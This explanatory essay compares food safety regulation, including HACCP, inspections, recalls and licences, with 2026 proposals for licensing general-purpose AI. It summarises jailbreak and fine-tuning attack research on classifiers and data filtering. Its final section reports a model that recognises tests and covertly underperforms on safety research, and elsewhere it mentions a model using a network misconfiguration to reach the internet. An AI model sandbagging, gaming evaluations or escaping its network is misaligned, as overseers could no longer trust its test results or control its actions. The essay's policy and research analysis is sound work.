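# Food safety regulation as a template for licensing general-purpose AI products

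## How food is regulated and why AI is compared with it

Food safety regulation is the set of laws and inspections governments use to try to keep contaminated, spoiled or fraudulent food off the market. Its modern form dates from around 1900, when railways and canneries began to supply city dwellers with food from plants they would never see. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers meat, poultry and some egg products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers nearly everything else. European Union regulations apply directly in all member states, and national authorities enforce them. People who want governments to control artificial intelligence have cited food regulation as a precedent, along with the rules for medicines and aircraft. They often don't distinguish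 between these precedents, although a drug company needs government approval for each new medicine, while a dairy can sell a new carton of milk without it.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared the regulation of AI with that of milk in a BBC interview of October 2026. He said that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI" and that every carton of milk in a grocery store faces safety rules and inspection, according to *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026) lists what he asked for. He wanted an emergency brake on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. He also wanted a legal duty to write incident reports and warn the victims when an AI agent, meaning a model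 that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, breaks into their systems. The measure he called biggest and most important was a sign-off by government evaluators before a company releases one of the strongest models.

Milk is a precedent for only part of that list. American states give dairies permits under the Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, a model code that the FDA publishes. In the most common process, the plant must heat the milk to about 72 °C for at least 15 seconds and record the temperature. Inspectors visit every few months and take samples. A dairy that meets these conditions can launch a new brand of milk without an official approving it first. Smith's other example, passenger aircraft, is regulated the way he wants AI to be, since a regulator certifies each design before an airline can fly it. Food law does have a counterpart to his incident reports. Since 2009, a food company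 that finds a reasonable probability of serious illness or death from its product must generally tell the FDA within 24 hours.

### Adulterated food and the five tools

US food law centers on a ban on selling adulterated food, meaning food that the law treats as unsafe or unfit. Congress banned it from interstate trade in the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and widened the definition in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The 1938 act treats food as adulterated if it contains a poisonous or harmful substance that may injure health, or if it is filthy, putrid or decomposed. Food is also adulterated if a company prepared, packed or held it in unsanitary conditions where it may have picked up filth or become harmful. Under this clause, a prosecutor can rely on rats in the warehouse without showing that anyone fell sick or that the product contained germs. The EU's General Food Law,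 Regulation 178/2002, similarly bans food that injures health or is unfit for people to eat. US federal law has no such category for AI, and no federal statute makes it unlawful to release a model because its developer trained it carelessly or kept it in an insecure building.

Governments rely mainly on five tools to keep adulterated food off the market. One is the hazard analysis plan, or HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), in which the producer writes down what could go wrong and how it will stop it. NASA, the US Army and a food manufacturer developed the method in the 1960s, because testing enough finished food to be sure it was safe for astronauts would have used up most of the batch. The producer lists the likely hazards and then finds the critical control points, the production steps at which it can prevent a hazard, remove it or cut it to a safe level. For each one,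 it sets a critical limit, a measurable value that the step must meet. In a dairy, the heating step is a critical control point, and its critical limit is 72 °C for 15 seconds. The plan also states who takes the readings, what happens to the product when a reading falls short, how the company checks that the plan works, and which records it keeps. The FDA built the approach into its rules for canned food in 1973 and required full plans for seafood in 1995. FSIS followed for meat and poultry in 1996, and the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required most other food plants to do something similar. In the EU, Regulation 852/2004 requires food businesses beyond the farm to have procedures based on HACCP principles.

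Congress made meat inspection compulsory in the Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the Chicago packing houses. Government inspectors still examine every carcass, and they visit meat-processing plants at least once per shift. Other food factories are inspected far less often. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the FDA the right to enter them, and the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires inspections at least every three years for high-risk plants and every five for the rest. The EU is also stricter about food of animal origin. Regulation 853/2004 sets extra hygiene rules for it, and most plants that handle it need a national authority's approval after a site visit, while a bakery or jam factory only has to register under Regulation 852/2004.

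A recall removes a product from the market after the company has sold it. Most food recalls are voluntary, at least in name, and the FDA published its procedure for them in 1978. Congress did not give the agency a general power to order food recalls until 2011. FSIS still cannot order a recall of meat, but companies have some reason to comply with its requests because it can detain the meat and pull its inspectors out of the plant. In Europe, Regulation 178/2002 requires a company with reason to believe that its food is unsafe to withdraw it at once, and to recall it from consumers if other measures will not protect them.

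Recalls depend on traceability, meaning records that let an investigator follow a product back to its source and forward to its buyers. Traceability entered general US food law through the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters. Each company must keep records one step back and one step forward, showing who supplied a food and who received it. No one holds records of the whole chain, so an investigator has to reconstruct it company by company. Regulation 178/2002 imposes the same one-step rule in the EU. The 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act required the FDA to set more detailed record-keeping rules for high-risk foods such as leafy greens and soft cheeses. The agency issued that rule in 2022, and companies have until July 2028 to comply.

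State courts, not Congress, created strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller was careful. Courts had long let people who ate bad food sue on an implied promise that it was fit to eat. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to products in general in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a power tool. Two years later the American Law Institute wrote the rule into its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many state courts follow. Someone who catches *Salmonella* from peanut butter therefore has to prove that the jar was contaminated and caused the illness, which can be hard, but not that the factory broke a rule. The EU adopted strict liability by directive in 1985. A 2024 replacement, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product.

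### Permission for a plant and permission for a product

None of the five tools is a licence, but food law has more than one way of deciding who may produce food. An American meat plant needs a grant of inspection, which the owner must apply for from FSIS before opening, with written sanitation procedures and a hazard analysis ready. A new plant first receives a conditional grant of up to 90 days, during which it must show that its HACCP plan works on its own production line. FSIS can shut a plant without a court order by suspending inspection, because meat cannot legally enter interstate trade without the inspectors' mark.

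The FDA requires much less. Under the 2002 Act, a food plant registers by filing its address, its contacts and the kinds of food it handles, and it renews the registration every two years. The agency doesn't have to inspect the plant or review its hazard plan first. Registration served mainly as a list of plants until the 2011 Act let the FDA suspend it when a plant's food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, which bars the plant from shipping food. The agency first used this power in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico, after a *Salmonella* outbreak.

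Canada's food rules come closest to what most people mean by licensing. The Safe Food for Canadians Regulations took effect in January 2019 and replaced fourteen older sets of rules. A business that imports food, or prepares it for export or for sale in another province, needs a licence from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency and must renew it every two years. The holder must control its hazards and, unless it is very small, write the controls down in a preventive control plan, which is a HACCP plan with some additions. It must also keep one-step traceability records and produce them within 24 hours of a request from the agency. The agency may suspend or cancel the licence if the holder fails to meet any of these duties, so the licence is a way to enforce several regulatory tools.

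The American grant, the FDA registration and the Canadian licence all attach to a place or a business. A facility licence, in this sense, is government permission to operate a plant. To sell a new flavour, a Canadian soup maker with a valid licence updates its own plan and starts production.

Under product approval, the government must approve each product before anyone can sell it. Drugs are the standard case. The 1938 Act made companies file evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and amendments in 1962 required proof that the drug works and explicit approval from the FDA. The company runs trials in people for a stated use, the agency reviews the data, and the burden of proof stays with the company throughout. Food law requires similar approval for new additives. Since 1958, a manufacturer that wants to use one has had to petition the FDA and show a reasonable certainty of no harm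 at the proposed level of use. The EU also authorises additives one by one. In the US, however, a company may decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and skip the petition. Ordinary food, such as milk, doesn't need product approval.

### What AI licensing proposals borrowed

Most proposals for licensing AI focus on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines them in nearly the same way. A hospital's note-taking tool, a programmer's assistant and a bank's help line may all use the same model, so a fault in it can affect all of them, much as one contaminated batch of peanut paste can end up in crackers, ice cream and pet food.

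The same models are often dual use, meaning that one capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The example that has driven American policy in 2026 is Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. An attacker could use the same capability to break in. President Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), had already tried to make dual use a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". The category covered large, broadly capable models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and it included models whose developers had added safeguards.

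The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run it. Safeguards matter less for these models because anyone who downloads one can remove them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that a government review that gives credit for built-in safeguards might be prohibitively hard for open-weight models to pass.

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would approve some algorithms before sale. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Altman's proposal would license the developer, as food regulators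 license businesses, while Marcus's would review the model, as drug regulators review a drug before approving it.

That spring Microsoft used banking as its model instead. Smith wanted a new US regulator and rules like those that make banks watch for fraud and terrorist finance, as Kahn reported in *Microsoft* (2023). The emergency brake from his 2026 interview was already among the proposals he set out for the company in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023). In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. The licence would depend on the developer's programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. This framework looks most like the Canadian food licence of the 2023 proposals, though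 the senators did not present it that way.

Researchers who worked out the analogy in detail compared AI with medical products. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, takes the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices as its main model. It proposes that developers of foundation models, roughly the same thing as general-purpose models, carry the burden of proof and pass approval gates, and that regulators be able to examine the evidence directly and keep monitoring after release. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute in New York, draws on the knowledge of FDA experts. Much of it concerns the agency's control over market entry and how that control makes companies produce evidence about their drugs that nobody would otherwise have. Both reports are useful on what approval can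 do, but neither covers the FDA's regulation of food, where the agency supervises far more companies and approves hardly any of their products.

The drug analogy came closest to government policy in May 2026. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was studying an executive order that would allow the release of new AI models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). He had Mythos and its hacking ability in mind. The White House began to retreat that evening, when Susie Wiles, its chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Law, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). The next day a senior official said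 that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted partnership with companies (POLITICO, *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, 2026). By July, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (summarised in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). He objected to an agency that would make a company hire a team of lawyers before it could release a model.

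Hassett's comparison did not fit the plan he was describing. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, found that a leaked draft of the order made participation voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. He also noted that the FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and whose decisions companies can challenge in court, whereas the draft gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would do it in secret. Food inspection differs from the draft in the same way, since a meat packer can read the regulation that the inspector applies and appeal the inspector's decision.

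### US federal policy in late 2026

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, including its request that developers run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses. PBS reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony for a replacement order on 21 May 2026 because he feared the text would slow American companies down, then signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The May draft gave the government 90 days of access to the strongest models before launch, which the signed order cut to at most 30.

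The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells several agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is weaker than FDA registration, which is compulsory. Developers also cannot look up the threshold as a dairy can look up the pasteurisation temperature of 72 °C, because the measurements behind it are classified and the government shares them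 only "as appropriate". The order does direct the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Görgen noticed the same imbalance in the draft, which relied on criminal law to control users but on goodwill from developers. Food law, by contrast, puts most of its duties on the producer.

Less than two weeks after the signing, the administration departed from the text by blocking access to Mythos worldwide and holding back a new OpenAI model, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a government that says AI should go unregulated but steers the industry case by case. In a July interview, Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026). In September the White House again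 asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, according to Constantin. So the United States has had something like stop orders for AI, without the published standard or route of appeal that a food company would expect. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing such a process might depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of promises at the White House. Microsoft did not sign. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though this is apparently the same text. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended,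 to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, to bring in outside evaluators, and to have an independent board committee review progress reports on these controls.

The Joint Commitment resembles the hazard plan, in which the company also writes and runs its own controls. But a meat plant's plan contains numerical limits, and a government inspector reads the records and can stop production. The Joint Commitment has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Two weeks later Smith said voluntary pledges of this kind were a good step but no longer enough.

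Congress has passed no law that would change this. In March the White House asked it to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien, 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*). In June members of both parties circulated a discussion draft to create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The scope of the suspension matters because New York and California already have laws on the strongest models. By the end of September Congress was at an impasse, Duball writes, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the House task force's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

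The proposals discussed before the November midterm elections had moved away from the drug model. Lorica, a sceptic of new regulation, reviewed the main ones in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). Several would regulate a developer's premises and working methods, through security requirements for the computers used to train models, a duty to watch for unauthorised activity by AI agents and report serious incidents, and an evaluation of each internal model before the company uses it to build the next one. Others would give outside testers access to internal models, make the voluntary promises binding, or require insurance. Most of these measures have counterparts in food regulation. Lorica considered the security rules the least controversial and noted that in September an internal OpenAI model had exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet.

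He is less sure about who should do the testing. Governments will struggle to hire enough people who understand the models, and he does not trust developers to grade themselves. One suggestion is to use private testing firms, but he recalls that before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and plenty of bad mortgage debt received top ratings. American meat inspection has largely avoided that arrangement because taxpayers pay for inspectors' regular shifts, and plants pay only for overtime and holidays.

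## Laboratory evidence: controlling a hazard during production

Microsoft's Brad Smith wants government evaluators to approve a finished model before the public can use it. Food companies once relied on the same kind of check. They made a batch, sent samples to a laboratory and shipped the rest if the samples came back clean. Most now treat that test as a backup and focus on measuring the production process.

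### Food for astronauts

Pillsbury, an American flour company, joined the team developing food for space flight in 1959, according to Food Safety Magazine. It worked with scientists from the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, and with Paul Lachance of NASA, who set strict limits on bacteria. Because vomiting inside a space suit could kill an astronaut, Lachance's team tested the finished food for the early Gemini flights thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another. He described this in an interview used in NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*.

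From 1963 the Apollo programme gave all its contractors reliability guidelines based partly on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a military method in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. NASA wrote the guidelines for spacecraft hardware, but it also classed food as critical to the mission. Lachance and Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's microbiologist, applied the method to recipes. They looked for every point where a hazard could enter, worked out how to prevent or remove it there, and measured frequently at those points. The programme left out any food that had no adequate control point, according to *HACCP Is Dead*, a commentary from the Institute of Food Technologists.

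Dowdy notes in *From Mercury to the ISS* that Pillsbury adopted the method in its plants because of a food safety problem. The company presented it to the rest of the industry in 1971. That summer canned soup caused fatal botulism, a paralysing illness, and the canners' trade association asked the FDA for rules. The FDA had Pillsbury train FDA inspectors.

### Why sampling misses rare faults

The main argument against relying on finished-product tests is that they can easily miss rare contamination. Suppose a fraction *p* of the units in a batch carries a pathogen and a laboratory tests *n* units at random. The chance that all the samples are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding the pathogen is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one unit in 1,000 carries *Salmonella*, the chance that 60 samples all come back clean is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. A 95% chance of detecting the contamination requires 2,995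 samples, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Share of bad units | Chance that 60 samples find one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 2,995,731 |

The FDA's strictest sampling plan tests 60 units from a lot of food that infants, the old or the sick will eat without further cooking. Other ready-to-eat food requires 30 units, and food that someone will cook first requires 15 (Andrews and Hammack, 2022, *Bacteriological Analytical Manual*). A single positive result is enough to reject the lot. The strictest plan catches heavy contamination, but a batch of infant food with one bad pack in 1,000 would usually pass. Zwietering, Jacxsens and colleagues (2016), in *Relevance of microbial finished product testing in food safety management*, give the example of 100,000 chocolate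 bars of which 1,000 carry *Salmonella*. Testing 60 bars would miss the contamination 55% of the time.

In slides for an October 2025 workshop, Marcel Zwietering of Wageningen University gave the example of a factory that makes 100,000 bars a day, of which one in 10,000 contains a single *Salmonella* cell. Ten contaminated bars leave the factory every day, and as Zwietering (2025) wrote, "Low risk per serving is not low number of cases." If the laboratory tests five bars a day, its daily chance of catching a contaminated one is about 0.05%, so finding one would take 2,000 days on average, or five and a half years. Results also take days to arrive, and FAO, the UN's food agency, warns that such testing gives a factory a strong but false sense of control.

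The same formula applies to an AI system that fails once in a million uses, for example by recommending a lethal drug dose. A test of a million prompts would still miss the fault 37% of the time, and it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. AI developers have an advantage over chocolate makers, because a test does not use up the product and a computer can run three million prompts. But a person or a program has to grade the answers, and a grader that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers would produce about 300 false alarms for every three real failures.

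The formula also assumes that testers draw at random from the conditions the product will meet. Zwietering and colleagues point out that contamination is often clumped in one part of a batch, which violates this assumption for food. The violation is worse for AI when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker looks for the one prompt in a million that works and can then reuse it or post it online. Random testing therefore helps a regulator estimate the risk of accidents much more than the risk of misuse.

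### The seven principles, applied to a beef patty

The three principles from the Apollo work have since become seven. The standard American account is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) by NACMCF, a committee that advises the US food agencies. The guidelines use a plant that makes frozen cooked beef patties as their running example.

1. **Hazard analysis.** Raw beef can carry *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*, and the plant's team judges both likely enough to need control.
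2. **Critical control points.** Cooking is the step that kills these bacteria.
3. **Critical limits.** The team settles on the equivalent of 155 °F (68 °C) for 16 seconds. One plant turns this into limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and the thickness and composition of the patty. Another measures the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven.
4. **Monitoring.** Workers or instruments take the readings, continuously if possible.
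5. **Corrective action.** If the belt runs too fast, the plant holds back the patties, decides what to do with them and fixes the cause.
6. **Verification.** A supervisor checks the readings once a shift, quality staff review the records monthly, and an independent expert reviews the whole system every year.
7. **Records.** The plant keeps the plan, the reasoning behind it and the daily readings.

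The committee sees little use for bacterial tests in step 4 because they are slow and require too many samples. Its example is pasteurised milk, for which the dairy relies on time and temperature and does not test the heated milk for surviving bacteria. The committee also warns that if the team overlooks a hazard in the first step, the plan will not work however carefully the staff follow it. Judging whether compulsory plans have reduced illness requires outbreak data rather than laboratory work.

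### Three minutes at 121 °C

The best-supported critical limit in food is the one for canned low-acid foods, such as beans, meat and most soups. Spores of the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* survive boiling and can grow in a sealed can, producing the toxin that causes botulism. *Principles of Thermal Processing* (2022), a set of USDA training slides, describes how laboratories measure the spores' heat resistance. Technicians put a known number of spores into small containers of liquid or food, heat the containers at one temperature for different lengths of time, and see how many spores survive. They then repeat the test at other temperatures.

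At a constant temperature, each minute of heating kills the same proportion of the remaining spores. The D-value is the time it takes to kill 90% of them. After *t* minutes, the number left is N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D), where N₀ is the starting number. *Occurrence, Growth and Survival*, from the UK's advisory committee on food microbiology (ACMSF), gives a standard D-value of 0.21 minutes at 121.1 °C (250 °F). The traditional target is to cut the number of spores by a factor of 10¹², or twelve successive 90% cuts, which takes 12 × 0.21 = 2.52 minutes. USDA uses a D-value of 0.23 minutes and rounds the resulting 2.76 minutes up to 3. The British committee also keeps the limit at 3 minutes. The time rises tenfold for every 10 °C drop in temperature, so at 111.1 °C the same kill would take about 25 minutes.

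Surveys typically find 5 to 10 spores per kilogram of raw ingredients. A 400-gram can might therefore start with four, and on paper only one can in 250 billion would keep a live one. The British committee doesn't take this figure literally, and reports that most experts now equate the 12-fold target with a chance of growth between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The D-value also varies, with a mean of 0.19 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.11 in an analysis of data up to 2014. For spores one standard deviation hardier than average, three minutes would achieve about ten 90% cuts instead of twelve. Experts can disagree about whether the process achieves ten cuts or twelve because all the plausible answers are safe enough. Esty and Meyer made the original measurements on 109 strains in 1922, and according to a lecture from IFTPS, a professional body for thermal processing, the process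 built on them has worked for a century.

A cannery also has to show that every can receives the heat. Engineers place a temperature sensor at the can's cold spot, which warms most slowly. In one example from the USDA slides, putting 9.2 ounces of beans into a can instead of 7.8 raised the process time from 41 to 66 minutes. The approved time therefore applies to one product in one size of can on one type of machine, and the company must consult a specialist before it changes anything. The cannery can confirm the calculation by running cans seeded with spores.

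The limit depends on a laboratory result about how heat kills spores and on measurements in the plant of how heat reaches the food. NACMCF asks for both whenever a company validates a plan.

### Looking for critical control points in AI

An AI developer also has a production line. It collects text, trains a model on it, trains the model further to behave well, tests it, and either puts it online behind filters or publishes its parameters. Any of these steps could in principle serve as a critical control point. Some safety engineers doubt that analyzing single steps is the right approach. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts a rival method of hazard analysis, STPA, which treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its staff and managers. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each process, then identifies which commands would cause harm if they were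 given at the wrong moment or not given at all. The paper applies the method to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators.

They also note that any such method is difficult to apply to AI, because people agree that a plane crash is unsafe but disagree about which outputs of an AI system are harmful. HACCP needs that agreement even more than STPA does, because a critical limit cannot be set until someone has defined the hazard. There is little dispute that help with making a biological weapon is a hazard, and most of the controlled experiments concern it.

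The closest equivalent to cooking is removing dangerous material from the text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The models differed only in their training data, and one was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers compiled a list of terms from a collection of papers on dual-use biology and flagged any document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the main training set. In one version, they discarded every flagged document. In another, for the last part of training, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

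The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics. When they had to evaluate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in other subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge through further training, as anyone could with an open-weight model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within a few hundred steps of further training on harmful text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. They also resisted further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which was enough to undo the comparison safeguard, a method called circuit breaking that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

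The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of tampering, a result that resembles a critical limit more than anything else in the AI literature. But the researchers stopped there, and did not derive a law like the D-value that would predict the result at 100,000 steps, or in a model a hundred times larger. An attacker could continue past 10,000 steps. The filtered models also made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one into the prompt, so the filter is simple to get around. Circuit breaking helped against that, and the two methods worked better together, but no combination withstood further training and supplied documents at once. Training the model on false biology did not help and sometimes improved its scores on the dangerous topics.

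Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, went further by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes. Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. The largest filtered model was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. But a filter that removed medical knowledge would also take away much of what doctors want from a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter out the knowledge and give trusted users access to a separate database, but a developer who publishes the model can't control access this way.

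### How much a classifier stops

A safeguard classifier, which works at a later stage, is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested such a system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss, had a model generate many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trained classifiers on the examples. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

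The researchers first offered outsiders a reward for jailbreaking an early version of the model protected by classifiers. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people tried, and none found a jailbreak that drew out detailed answers to most of the target questions. However, that version refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing to run. The researchers then built a version that needed less computing and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people tried to jailbreak the system, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

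The fall from 86% to 4.4% is a reduction of about 1.3 powers of ten, compared with twelve for botulinum spores in canning, though the comparison is crude. Attackers can also try again. If attempts were independent, a person with a 4.4% chance each time would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors its traffic can close the account long before the fiftieth, so classifiers work best together with monitoring.

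The computing that classifiers need has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses little computing screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to one that uses more. The system needed a fortieth of the computing of the paper's own baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic added a classifier to its Fable 5 model in 2026. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the paper's system, nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These experiments measure how often a classifier blocks forbidden answers but not how much harm the answers would have caused, whereas a dairy can look up how much harm its bacteria cause.

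### Can the hazard be measured as a dose?

Heat and bacterial contamination can be measured in standard units, but a model's biological risk is usually measured with a multiple-choice test, on which it is easy to score well without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on one widely used test, compared with 25% for guessing. They had to discard every question that other models could answer from the options alone.

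*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on what people with little laboratory experience could do with a model's help. The researchers recruited 153 such people, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers supplied goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

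Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help with some parts. The AI group succeeded more often at growing human cells (69% against 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days earlier. They also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

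That range includes both a modest hindrance and a serious increase in risk. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to support firm conclusions. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%. Trials of that size would be slow and expensive, and a regulator would want a new one for each major model.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether a larger dose had a larger effect, as a toxicologist would, and found that people who exchanged more text with the models in the cell-growing task were not reliably more successful. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that are hard for a beginner to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The trial showed that high scores on biology tests did not carry over into laboratory skill in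 2025, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Canners still use Esty and Meyer's measurements because the spores have hardly changed, but the main product in this trial had been superseded before the paper came out.

### Tests that the product can recognise

A spore's resistance to heat depends on how it grew and what food surrounds it, but tests of the strongest AI models have a further problem because these models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning much more often than its predecessor that it might be taking a test, according to the AI news site Transformer. It also wrote down less of its reasoning overall, so it may have suspected a test more often than its written reasoning shows. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this weakened its tests, since a model that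 behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere.

OpenAI then found that the same model could do poor work without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports that staff noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI set up matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. The shortfall was associated with ethical doubts in Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful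 answers.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the gap, which matters more for licensing than its size. An evaluator who saw only the 10% would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. A license granted only to models below some level of dangerous ability would depend on the model performing as well as it can in the test. Companies increasingly use their models to build safeguards, so the problem also affects the developer's own controls, much as a HACCP plan would suffer if a member of the team writing it did bad work on purpose.

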